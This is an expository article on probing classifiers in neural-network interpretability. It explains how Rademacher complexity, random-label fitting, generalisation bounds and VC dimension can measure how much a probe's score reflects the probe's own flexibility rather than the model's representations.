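# Rademacher Complexity as a Measure of Probe Flexibility in Interpretability

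## Why might a high probe score tell us about the probe and not the model?

Probing is a way to study what information a neural network holds in its internal activity. A researcher records the numbers that a trained network computes partway through processing an input, then trains a much smaller model, called the probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers. If the probe predicts well, researchers often conclude that the network represents the property. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools in the field.

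A probe is a learning system, so a flexible one can reach a high score through its own learning. How much we can learn about the network from a score therefore depends on how flexible the probe was. Rademacher complexity, a quantity from statistical learning theory, is one possible measure of that flexibility.

### Representations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which can be words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position in the text. An input's representation at a given layer, written h, is the vector the network produces for it at that layer.

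The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music". *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses this word to show that labelling parts of speech requires context. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the fifth layer of a network separates the two uses. They run thousands of hand-tagged sentences through the frozen network, save the fifth-layer vector for every word, and train a probe to predict the tag from the vector.

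The simplest common choice is a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) writes it as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector being classified. The matrix W has one row of weights per tag, so Wh gives each tag a score. The vector b shifts those scores, and softmax converts them into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to give the correct tags high probability. With two tags, the probe draws a flat boundary through the space of vectors, with noun uses of "love" on one side and verb uses on the other.

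A probe with a hidden layer, also called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe's boundary bend. For vectors of 1,000 numbers and a set of 45 tags, a linear probe has 45,000 weights, while an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has 1,045,000. The probe class is the set of all functions that training could produce, and for this MLP it includes every linear probe and many other functions.

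A probe of that size may memorise its training tags, so researchers score it on held-out sentences, which are not used in training. This detects a probe that has only memorised its examples, but not one that has learned to tag. If h reveals which words are in the sentence, a flexible probe can learn from the hand-made tags that "love" after "they" is a verb. It will then do well on new sentences too, because the probe itself has learned to tag. A simpler method is to identify the word and return its usual tag, which works surprisingly often because most words are not very ambiguous.

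### Three claims behind one score

A held-out accuracy of 97% can be used to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the tag is decodable, meaning that some function of h predicts it well. A stronger claim is that the tag is easily accessible, meaning that a simple function is enough, so later layers could extract the tag with little work. The strongest is that the network uses the tag, meaning that the network's output depends on it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, found that researchers had taken good scores to show "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining the terms.

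Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between decodable and accessible information with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes. Both contain the information that there is a lion, but only the photograph would help a person who had to decide quickly whether to run.

A high probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, could decode nesting depth from small networks trained on brackets, yet deleting the decoded directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Their further tests suggest that the attention mechanism does use those directions, so calling them unused would be too strong. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image networks that count objects,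 swapping certain activations changed the network's answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) offers a philosophical version of these distinctions. It proposes that an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Probing gives evidence about the first condition and, with a well-chosen probe, the second. Testing the other two requires experiments that alter the activations.

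### Why a flexible enough probe has to succeed

The central difficulty, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, is that if a representation loses no information about the input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

If no two inputs share a representation, then h determines the sentence and the word's position in it, so some function recovers both from h. A competent reader can tell from the sentence whether "love" is a noun or a verb, so there is also a function from h to the tag. A probe class that can approximate this function, given enough tagged sentences to find it, will score as high as the text allows. MLPs are flexible enough in principle. A network with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so some continuous function maps every representation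 to its correct tag, and an MLP with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function.

Nothing in this chain required the network to do anything about nouns and verbs. It only had to keep different inputs apart.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT, an influential language model from 2018, gives different sentences different vectors. They reasoned that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence has negligible probability. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. If the model's components are mathematically smooth and its starting weights are random, then after any finite number of ordinary training steps, two different prompts produce the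 same final-position vector with probability zero. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in several models without finding a collision, and recovered exact input text from the hidden states at all positions of a layer.

The theorem has limits that matter for probing. In a decoder-only model, the vector at a position depends only on the text up to that point, so a probe cannot recover "is blind" from the vector for "love" in "love is blind". Distinct vectors can also be very close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for the closest pair of prompts were only 0.001 apart. The function from vectors back to sentences may be so jagged that no probe of practical size, trained on a practical amount of data, can approximate it well. The lossless-encoding argument describes what happens as flexibility and data grow without limit, so it doesn't establish how close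 an ordinary MLP comes.

Information theory gives the argument a second half. Let T be the tag, S the sentence and R the representation. The mutual information between tag and representation is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing can lose information but never add any. Since the network computes R from S, I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). If the network is lossless, the same theorem applied to the way back gives

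I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S recovered from R) = I(T; S),

so all the terms are equal. This is the central result of Pimentel and colleagues: BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

If "represents the tag" means "contains information about the tag", then every lossless layer represents the tag equally, even in an untrained network. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) point out in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists know this problem as "decoding from the retina". Being able to decode objects from retinal activity does not show that the retina recognises them.

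*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model detected an unusual mode of response with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. An identical probe on a one-billion-parameter model that had never produced such responses still reached 0.72. The smaller model's activations carried information about how ambiguous the prompts were, which was enough to produce much of the score.

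### Restrict the probe, or use the strongest one

One response is to use a probe too simple to solve the task by itself. Alain and Bengio chose linear probes because an image classifier ends in a linear layer, so linear separability shows how close the network has come to a form that its last layer can use. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the error of their probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. Information about the image cannot increase with depth, so the probes must have measured how conveniently the network had arranged that information. This is good evidence that a restricted probe can detect processing by the network that mutual information misses.

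Hewitt and Liang compared simple and flexible probes on ELMo, a language network that predates BERT. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and an MLP 97.3%, so the extra flexibility barely improved accuracy. Yet the MLP did far better than the linear probe on a control task, where each word type has a randomly assigned answer. The gaps were larger for predicting which word each word grammatically depends on. The simplest probe reached 89.0%, an MLP with one hidden layer 92.3%, and one with two hidden layers 93.9%. The larger probes may have scored higher because ELMo encodes syntax in a curved form that the simplest probe misses, or because they did some of the parsing themselves, and the accuracies can't distinguish between these explanations.

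Restricting probes to simple functions can also mislead us. Most computation between the layers of a language model is nonlinear, as Ivanova and colleagues note, so a linear probe can miss information that the next layer could easily extract. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where a child's success shows that an adult could follow the clues too, but a child's failure doesn't show that an adult would fail. A simple probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Yetman recounts an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes separated true from false statements with accuracies between 72% and 97%, then did much worse on negated versions of the statements, in some cases worse than chance. The probes had probably learned a feature that only correlated with truth in the training data.

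Even a linear probe can be flexible if it has many inputs. Some early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, produce a few million numbers per image, and Alain and Bengio found that a single linear probe on such a layer could take up gigabytes. They warned that if probes had enough inputs to overfit, the measurements would be "entirely meaningless".

Pimentel and colleagues took the opposite course and argued for the best-performing probe available, whatever its size. Their reason is a bound. Let q be the probabilities that a probe assigns to the tags. Its average prediction loss, the cross-entropy, is

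H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL,

where KL is never negative and measures how far q lies from the true probabilities. So H(T) − H_q(T | R) can only underestimate the mutual information, and a weaker probe underestimates it by more. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy", because the two amount to the same thing.

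Even the strongest probes in Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment partly measured how easy the information was to extract. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep MLPs and kept the best, across eleven languages. In English, BERT's vectors reduced uncertainty about the tags from 3.61 bits to 0.23. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector and so has the same vector for both uses of "love", reduced it to 0.39. But in six of the eleven languages, fastText did as well as BERT or slightly better. If BERT is lossless, fastText cannot have higher true mutual information with the tags, because BERT's vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set.

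They also accepted the wider point that a perfect probe yields insights "about language and not about the actual representations". They urged others to define ease of extraction rigorously but did not attempt this themselves.

The two camps are mostly answering different questions. Pimentel and colleagues are right about how to estimate information. But for a lossless network, the amount of information is fixed before anyone trains a probe, so a researcher who wants to learn about the network has to ask how accessible the information is, which requires limiting the probe. Barez and colleagues distinguish properties that are "computable from" a representation from those "encoded in" it. They also advise limiting the probe, recommending the least expressive one that will do, but their advice lacks a scale for judging whether a probe is simple enough.

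### What a measure of flexibility would have to do

The labels "linear" and "MLP" describe a probe's architecture but not how flexible it is. Any sensible measure of flexibility would give very different values to a linear probe on 50 numbers and a linear probe on two million. The measure would therefore have to account for the actual representations, the limits on the probe's weights and the number of training examples. Researchers would also need to be able to calculate or estimate it for the probes they train.

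The measure of flexibility would then have to relate to the probe's score. A researcher should be able to use it to work out how well the probe could have tagged "love" through its own fitting alone, and attribute only the rest of the score to the representation.

A probe can score highly in two ways that tell us little about the model. It can memorise labels, which we can assess by measuring how many labellings the probe class can fit. It can also learn the tagging rule itself, from word identities that the network has merely passed along. A probe too limited to fit arbitrary labels may still be able to learn one easy rule, so the measure would also have to account for the difficulty of the property.

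Some researchers address this second danger by comparing the probe with baselines. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe's score as evidence about the model only to the extent that it beats both always guessing the most common answer and a classifier that sees only the text of the question. A measure of flexibility could settle the matter alone only if it showed that the probe could not have gained that margin by extracting more from the same text.

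## What does Rademacher complexity measure, and what is its value for a linear probe?

Suppose a researcher saves the vectors for a few thousand words and replaces each word's noun or verb tag with one chosen by a coin toss. The new tags have no connection to the vectors. If, for most sequences of tosses, some probe in the class can still match 80% of the tags, then the class is flexible enough to fit noise on this sample. Rademacher complexity is the best agreement that any probe in the class can reach, averaged over all possible sequences of tosses.

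### The definition

Write +1 for a noun and −1 for a verb, h₁, …, hₙ for the representations of n words, and F for the probe class. Each function f in F turns a representation into a score. The coin-flip labels σ₁, …, σₙ are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Statisticians call them Rademacher variables. The empirical Rademacher complexity is

R̂(F) = E_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(hᵢ) ].

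If f only returns +1 or −1, the product σᵢ f(hᵢ) is +1 where the probe agrees with the coin and −1 where it disagrees. The supremum (sup) is the highest agreement available in the class, and E_σ averages this over all 2ⁿ labellings. The result is specific to one sample, and averaging it over all samples of size n from the same source gives the Rademacher complexity proper, Rₙ(F). The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* defines both quantities this way. In *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) use 2/n instead of 1/n and take the absolute value of the sum, which makes their values exactly twice as large for the linear probes below.

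For probes that return +1 or −1, the definition is accuracy on a different scale. A probe that matches a fraction A of the labels scores A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1, so

R̂(F) = 2 × (average best accuracy on coin-flip labels) − 1.

A class with only one function has complexity 0, since a fixed function matches half the random labels on average. A class that can fit every labelling has complexity 1. A value of 0.3 means the best probe matches 65% of random labels on average.

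The formula does not use the correct tags, so for the same words and the same probe class, complexity is the same whether the researcher cares about nouns and verbs or about whether the word contains the letter T. *Human Rademacher Complexity*, by Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, shows this with people in place of probes. They gave 80 students lists of words or computer-generated shapes with random A and B labels, allowed three minutes of study, and later asked them to recall the labels. One student remembered the labels by making up a story in which a queen sits in a meadow until a grenade starts a conflict, with B for "before" and A for "after". On the scale used here, complexity for five words was 0.88, equivalent to about 94% accuracy. For 40 items, their published bounds imply about 0.34 for words and 0.15 for shapes. Complexity therefore fell with more examples and depended on the material,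 but for a given list of words it would be the same for a task about their emotional tone as for one about their length.

Rademacher complexity therefore can't meet one requirement from the previous section, which was to account for the difficulty of the property.

### Three points on a line

We can work out a small case by hand. Let each representation be a single number, and take three examples with values a < b < c. A linear probe in one dimension is a threshold classifier, which labels everything on one side of a cut-off +1 and everything on the other side −1. Either side can be +1.

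| Coin-flip labels for a, b, c | Labels the best threshold matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| + + − | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| + − − | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| − − − | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| − − + | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| − + + | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| + − + | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |
| − + − | 2 of 3 | 1/3 |

Thresholds fit six of the eight labellings exactly. The other two would need a second cut-off, so the best threshold matches two points of three, and its agreement is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The average is

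(6 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 8 = 5/6.

The value depends on the data as well as the probe class. If only the right-hand side may be +1, thresholds fit four labellings exactly and the value falls to 2/3. With both orientations and a fourth point, it is 3/4. In the original set-up, the value also falls to 2/3 if b and c are the same number, because no function can give two identical representations different labels. A network that maps many inputs close together therefore makes any smooth probe less flexible on those inputs.

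### Linear probes with limited weights

With two tags, a linear probe needs only one vector of weights w, and the sign of the score w · h decides the tag. The scores can be any real number. Multiplying all the weights by ten also multiplies the sum in the definition by ten, so a class of linear probes with no limit on scale has infinite complexity. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), which applies the same definition to methods for explaining single predictions, notes that this can happen for real-valued functions in general. A finite value requires a limit on either the weights or the scores.

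Take the weights first, and allow every w whose length ‖w‖ is at most B. Bartlett and Mendelson prove the bound for a wider family of models, and for a linear probe the proof is short. Since Σᵢ σᵢ (w · hᵢ) = w · s, where s = Σᵢ σᵢhᵢ, the best choice of w points in the same direction as s and has length B. This gives

R̂ = (B/n) E‖s‖.

The average length of s is at most the square root of its average squared length. Multiplying out ‖s‖² gives the squared lengths ‖hᵢ‖² plus cross terms σᵢσⱼ(hᵢ · hⱼ). The cross terms average to zero, because two independent coins agree as often as they disagree. What remains is

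R̂ ≤ (B/n) √(Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖²) = B √(M²/n),

where M² is the mean squared length of the activation vectors.

Only the step from average length to root mean square loosens the bound, and often only slightly. In *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019) calculate the exact value for vectors with independent random entries. Their value equals this bound in the limit where the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together.

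The number of dimensions affects the formula only through M². A probe on million-dimensional vectors can have a lower complexity than a probe on fifty-dimensional vectors if the vectors are shorter or the weights are smaller. Halving the bound requires four times as many examples.

### Linear probes with limited scores

Many researchers train probes with no limit on the weights, and activations have no natural scale, since one layer's vectors may be a hundred times longer than another's. We can instead limit the scores by allowing every w whose mean squared score on the sample is at most one. The bound for this class is derived here from standard linear algebra, not quoted from a paper.

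Stack the n activation vectors as the rows of a matrix H, and let r be its rank, meaning the number of independent directions among the rows. A probe's scores on the whole sample form a list of n numbers, u = Hw. The lists that linear probes can produce fill an r-dimensional subspace of the space of all such lists, and the limit on the scores means that ‖u‖ is at most √n. To agree with the coin flips as well as possible, u should point along Pσ, the part of σ that lies inside the subspace. So

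R̂ = (1/n) √n E‖Pσ‖ = E‖Pσ‖ / √n.

The coin flips have an average squared length of 1 along any single direction, and the subspace has r perpendicular directions, so the average of ‖Pσ‖² is r. Taking the square root as before,

R̂ ≤ √(r/n).

Stretching or rotating the activations leaves this bound unchanged, because neither changes the rank. An offset b in the probe adds a column of ones to H, which raises the rank by at most one. If the rank reaches n, which can happen when the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, the subspace contains every labelling and the value is exactly 1.

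The two limits can give quite different answers for the same activations. As an illustration, suppose there are 100,000 words, each with a vector of 1,000 numbers. Fifty directions have a mean square of 1 and the other 950 have a mean square of 0.0001, as might happen if most of the layer's activity lies in a few directions. All 1,000 directions count towards the rank, so the rank bound is √(1,000/100,000) = 0.1. With weights of length at most 1, M² is about 50.1 and the second bound is √(50.1/100,000), or about 0.022. The weak directions hardly contribute to the second bound because a probe would need weights a hundred times larger to get the same scores from them. If all 1,000 directions had a mean square of 1, both bounds would be 0.1.

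So "the complexity of a linear probe" is an incomplete description. A researcher who reports a value should also report which limit it is based on and whether training enforced that limit.

Neither bound applies directly to accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the score. Matching the sign of each label is easier than producing scores that correlate with the labels. For Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, Abbara and colleagues show that linear classifiers can fit essentially all random labellings of up to 2d examples, so their complexity in that range is 1. At n = 2d, the rank bound for scores is only √(1/2), or about 0.71. With many more examples than dimensions, the classifiers' complexity and the rank bound both fall in proportion to √(d/n).

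### What hidden layers change

An MLP with one hidden layer computes a score Σₖ aₖ g(vₖ · h), where g replaces negative numbers with zero, vₖ holds the weights into hidden unit k, and aₖ is the weight on that unit's output. Two of Bartlett and Mendelson's general rules are enough to bound its complexity. Combining functions from a class, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one, leaves the complexity unchanged. Passing a class through a function like g, which maps zero to zero and never changes faster than its input, at most doubles the complexity. If each vₖ has length at most B and the absolute values of the aₖ add up to at most A, it follows that

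Rₙ ≤ 2AB √(E‖h‖²/n),

where E‖h‖² is the mean squared length of activation vectors over the whole source of examples. This is 2A times the linear bound, and the number of hidden units is missing from it. A probe with ten hidden units and one with ten thousand have the same bound if they obey the same limits on their weights. Bartlett and Mendelson prove a similar theorem for a slightly different kind of hidden unit, limiting the sum of absolute weights into each unit instead of the length. The number of hidden units is absent there too, and the number of input dimensions enters only through the square root of its logarithm.

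Without limits on the weights, a network's width strongly affects how many random labels it can fit. Abbara and colleagues study a simplified network whose output is the majority value of K hidden units, each either +1 or −1. Calculations from statistical physics indicate that it can fit random labels on a number of Gaussian examples proportional to K√(log K) times d, compared with 2d for a linear classifier. For 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 dimensions, that suggests millions of examples, more than the number of hand-tagged words in most probing studies. An MLP probe trained without weight constraints may therefore have a complexity close to 1 on its training set, even if the same architecture has a low complexity under strict weight limits.

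### The generalisation bound

Statisticians developed Rademacher complexity to limit overfitting, meaning the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. Bartlett and Mendelson's main theorem for classifiers with outputs of +1 or −1, rewritten in the 1/n convention, is

true error of f ≤ training error of f + Rₙ(F) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The true error is the probability that f mislabels a new example from the same source. The training error is the fraction of training examples that f gets wrong. Rₙ(F) accounts for the choice of f from a flexible class. The last term covers the risk of an unrepresentative training sample, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.004.

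The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every f in the class at once, so it applies to whichever probe training selects. However, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that a complex class may contain functions that generalise well, and a guarantee for the whole class doesn't distinguish them from the rest. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* also gives a version that a researcher can apply to one sample, with R̂(F) in place of Rₙ(F) and 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n) as the last term.

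Abbara and colleagues explain informally why performance on random labels should matter for real ones. When labels are coin flips, every probe has a true error of 1/2. The lowest training error in the class averages (1 − R̂)/2, so the average gap is R̂/2. Fitting pure noise is about the worst overfitting a class can do. The theorem allows twice this gap because it must hold for every labelling rule and every probe in the class.

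The proof uses a technique called symmetrisation:

1. Define the worst gap as the largest difference, over all f in F, between true error and training error. Replacing one training example changes any probe's training error by at most 1/n, so it changes the worst gap by at most 1/n. A result called McDiarmid's inequality then keeps the worst gap within √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) of its average, with probability at least 1 − δ.
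2. To bound the average, imagine a second sample of n examples from the same source. A probe's true error is its average error on such a sample. The average worst gap is therefore at most the average of the largest difference between errors on the second sample and errors on the first.
3. Pair the examples of the two samples and toss a coin for each pair, swapping its members on tails. All the examples are independent draws from one source, so swapping makes no difference to the average. But a swap reverses the sign of that pair's contribution, which puts σᵢ in front of it.
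4. Split the result into one part for each sample. Each part is the Rademacher complexity of the probes' errors. An error equals (1 − y f(h))/2, where y is the correct label, so the complexity of the errors is half that of the probes. Two halves give Rₙ(F).

The swap is valid only if the examples are independent. Words from the same sentence are not independent, so applying the bound to them violates its assumption.

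For linear probes with limited weights, Bartlett and Mendelson give a second theorem that uses scores. The researcher chooses a margin γ and counts a training example as fully correct only if its score is at least γ from zero on the correct side. In the 1/n convention, the complexity term becomes (4/γ)Rₙ(F), and the last term becomes √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

In the earlier example of 100,000 words with 50 strong directions, suppose that a probe with weights of length at most 1 puts 97% of the training words on the correct side by at least 0.5. The three terms are then at most 0.03, 8 × 0.022 = 0.18 and 0.004. With 95% confidence, the true error is at most about 0.21, so the probe will tag at least about 79% of new words correctly. If all 1,000 directions were equally strong, the middle term would be 0.8, and the guaranteed accuracy would be worse than guessing. It would also be worse than guessing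 with 50 strong directions if the researcher had only 10,000 words.

Zhu and colleagues tested the first theorem on 40 more students, who learned real rules such as whether a word has more than five letters. Every student's test error was within the bound. But for students who learned from five words and made no training errors, the bound was 1.43, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Neal (2019) stresses in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that an upper limit on error, even a high one, gives no reason to expect the actual error to be large.

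A researcher who has held-out data hardly needs such a guarantee. If the researcher tests a finished probe on 10,000 new independent words, a standard calculation shows with 95% confidence that its true error is at most 0.012 above the measured one, which is far tighter than 0.18. Rademacher complexity is useful for probing because it gives a common scale for comparing the flexibility of different probe classes on the same activations.

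### How VC dimension differs

The older measure of capacity, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. Thresholds of either orientation can give two different points on a line all four labellings, but they can't give any three points all eight, so their VC dimension is 2. Linear classifiers with an offset in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1.

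Only one set of that size has to allow every labelling, so VC dimension reflects the arrangement of points easiest to fit. Rademacher complexity uses the points the researcher has. When b and c coincided in the example above, Rademacher complexity fell from 5/6 to 2/3, while the VC dimension stayed at 2. In a later paper, Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson say that measures that ignore the data distribution are typically conservative.

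The two measures are connected through the number of labellings a class can produce. If a class can produce at most N different labellings of n points, then its complexity is at most √(2 ln N / n), a consequence of what statisticians call Massart's lemma. For three points and N = 6, this gives 1.09, which is useless next to the true value of 5/6. On large samples it does better. As Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, shows, a class with VC dimension D can produce at most (en/D)^D labellings when n is at least D, so its complexity is at most

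√(2D ln(en/D) / n).

For a linear probe on 1,000 numbers with 100,000 examples, D is 1,001 and the upper bound is 0.34, which corresponds to matching 67% of random labels. Hebb's rule, which Abbara and colleagues use for the same purpose, gives a lower bound. It adds up the vectors labelled +1, subtracts those labelled −1, and uses the result as the probe's weights. If the vectors are Gaussian, this probe matches about 54% of random labels, so the complexity is between 0.08 and 0.34.

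Now suppose that all the activation vectors lie exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace. The VC dimension of linear classifiers on 1,000 numbers is still 1,001, but on this sample the probe can do no more than a linear classifier in 50 dimensions. The researcher may therefore set D = 51, which lowers the bound from 0.34 to 0.09. Bartlett and Mendelson call this sample-specific value of D the empirical VC dimension. Using it removes part of the disadvantage, but it is lower only when some directions are completely absent from the sample. Directions with a mean square of 0.0001 would still count in full, whereas they add almost nothing to the bound for limited weights.

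Rademacher complexity is also easier to measure than VC dimension. Zhu and colleagues note that establishing a VC dimension of m by experiment would require checking 2ᵐ labellings of some set and then ruling out every larger set. For Rademacher complexity, the hard part is finding the best probe for a given set of coin flips. Finding it exactly can be infeasible even for simple classes, so researchers usually train a probe on random labels and use its accuracy as an estimate. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single layer attached to an image classifier.

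## How is a probe's fit to random labels measured, and does the result describe the probe alone?

Measuring how well a probe fits random labels takes little more than the code that trained the real probe. For a noun–verb probe, the procedure is:

1. Run n words through the frozen network and save their vectors h₁, …, hₙ.
2. Toss a fair coin for each word and use the results, σ₁, …, σₙ, as the labels.
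3. Train a new probe on these labels, with the same architecture, regularisation and stopping rule as the real probe.
4. Find the fraction A of these same training words on which the probe matches the coin, and record 2A − 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new coin flips and new starting weights, and average the results.

The average is the random-label fit. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, warns that simulations of this kind are costly, since every set of coin flips needs its own search for the best function. But probes are small, and a few sets are usually enough. Changing one coin changes the best agreement in the class by at most 2/n, so a single set seldom gives a result far from the average over all sets. Bartlett and Mendelson prove this for one set, and Zhu and colleagues extend it to the mean of m sets. In the 1/n convention, the mean best agreement is within

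√(2 ln(2/δ) / nm)

of the complexity with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 words and δ = 0.05, that is 0.027 for one set and 0.009 for ten. With only 100 words, one set could be off by 0.27. The same argument works for a fixed sample of words. Only the coins then have to be independent, so it does no harm if some of the words come from the same sentence.

### What a trained probe can miss

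The guarantee depends on the best agreement with random labels that any probe in the class can reach, and training may not find that probe. Since a trained probe belongs to the class, its fit to random labels can't exceed this best agreement, so it gives a lower bound on the class's Rademacher complexity, apart from sampling error.

Training may not find the probe that best fits the random labels, because it may stop too early or use a poor learning rate. It also usually minimises cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it may settle on a probe that makes more mistakes but is less confident about them. Zhu and colleagues had the same problem when studying people, and had to assume that each student used the best rule they could come up with.

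A random-label fit of 0.9 is good evidence that the class is flexible. A fit of 0.1 is harder to interpret, because the class may be rigid or the training may have gone badly. Trying other learning rates and longer training would help tell these apart. Using the measured value in the generalisation bound also loses the guarantee, because the bound needs a value at least as large as the true complexity.

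A researcher can measure how well a linear probe fits random labels without training it, provided its weights have length at most B. The best agreement with one set of coin flips is exactly (B/n)‖Σᵢ σᵢhᵢ‖, as derived in the previous section. To compute it, the researcher adds the vectors of the words that came up heads, subtracts the others, and multiplies the length of the result by B/n. This gives the complexity of the probe's scores, not of its accuracy.

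When training is regularised, the fit to random labels describes the architecture together with the training procedure. This is often what a researcher wants to know, but it is not the complexity of the architecture. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) studies self-adaptive training, a method designed to cope with wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017 that the image networks it uses can fit arbitrary labels, so the complexity of the class is 1. Yet self-adaptive training failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and the measured complexity fell towards zero as the training set grew. The class still contained functions that fit the random labels, but training didn't reach them.

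With the same penalty on the weights, the random-label run may search a smaller set of probes than the real run did. When there are many more examples than dimensions, longer weights do little to improve the fit to random labels, so the penalty keeps them short. Longer weights improve the fit to real tags more. For a linear probe, the researcher can check this by measuring the length of the real probe's weights and using it as B in the exact formula.

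### Several tags, and shuffled tags

Part-of-speech tagging usually involves more than two tags, and the product σᵢ f(hᵢ) no longer makes sense. The simplest replacement is to draw each label at random from K possibilities and record accuracy. Chance is then 1/K, and the rescaled value

(A − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect fit. With two tags it equals 2A − 1. The rescaling is a convenience, and the theorems in the previous section don't cover it.

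Real tags are also uneven, since nouns are more common than interjections. Many researchers therefore shuffle the real tags among the words, which preserves the number of each tag. Magdon-Ismail's *Permutation Complexity Bound on Out-Sample Error* works out the theory for two classes. Permutation complexity has the same form as Rademacher complexity, with shuffled labels in place of coin flips. If the two classes are equally common, shuffling is equivalent to tossing coins on the condition that there are as many heads as tails. The resulting generalisation bound resembles the Rademacher one, but its last term is larger, at about 0.06 instead of 0.004 for 100,000 examples at 95% confidence. In tests on nine datasets, the permutation estimate was usually at least as good as the Rademacher estimate for choosing model size.

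Shuffling overestimates complexity when one tag dominates. If 90% of the words are nouns, a probe that always answers "noun" matches 90% of the shuffled tags and scores 0.8, although a single fixed function has a Rademacher complexity of 0. Magdon-Ismail acknowledges a bias on severely unbalanced data and conjectures that subtracting the average label would give a better bound.

A more common mistake is to score the probe on the wrong examples. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) trains linear probes to recover a model's estimate of a hidden state. To address the concern that an expressive enough linear map could fit any target, it shuffles the training labels, refits the probe and evaluates it on test examples with their correct labels. But even a probe that had memorised every shuffled label would fail this test, because the shuffled labels carry no information about the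 correct ones. Poor performance is therefore expected however flexible the probe is. To address the concern, the paper would have to report how well the probe fits the shuffled training labels.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same control appropriately, to test whether held-out performance depends on the match between labels and vectors or could come from label balance and the fitting procedure alone. A good score after shuffling the labels would reveal a fault in the experiment, such as test examples leaking into training.

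### Pareto Probing

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) propose training many probes on each representation and plotting their accuracy against their complexity, with memorisation of random labels as a measure of complexity. In an earlier paper on information theory, Pimentel had argued for using the strongest available probe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues agree with that paper that accuracy alone reveals nothing about the representation, but add that simplicity alone is no better guide.

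A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it is the Pareto hypervolume. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and two probes are optimal, one with complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.5, the other with complexity 0.6 and accuracy 0.8. The area is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52. A representation has a large hypervolume if simple probes do well on it.

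The experiments used BERT for Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish, and its relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa for English only. Three baselines gave each word the same vector in every context: fastText, random vectors, and "one-hot" vectors, which in principle encode only which word it is. The tasks included part-of-speech tagging and arc labelling, where the probe receives two words and names the grammatical relation between them.

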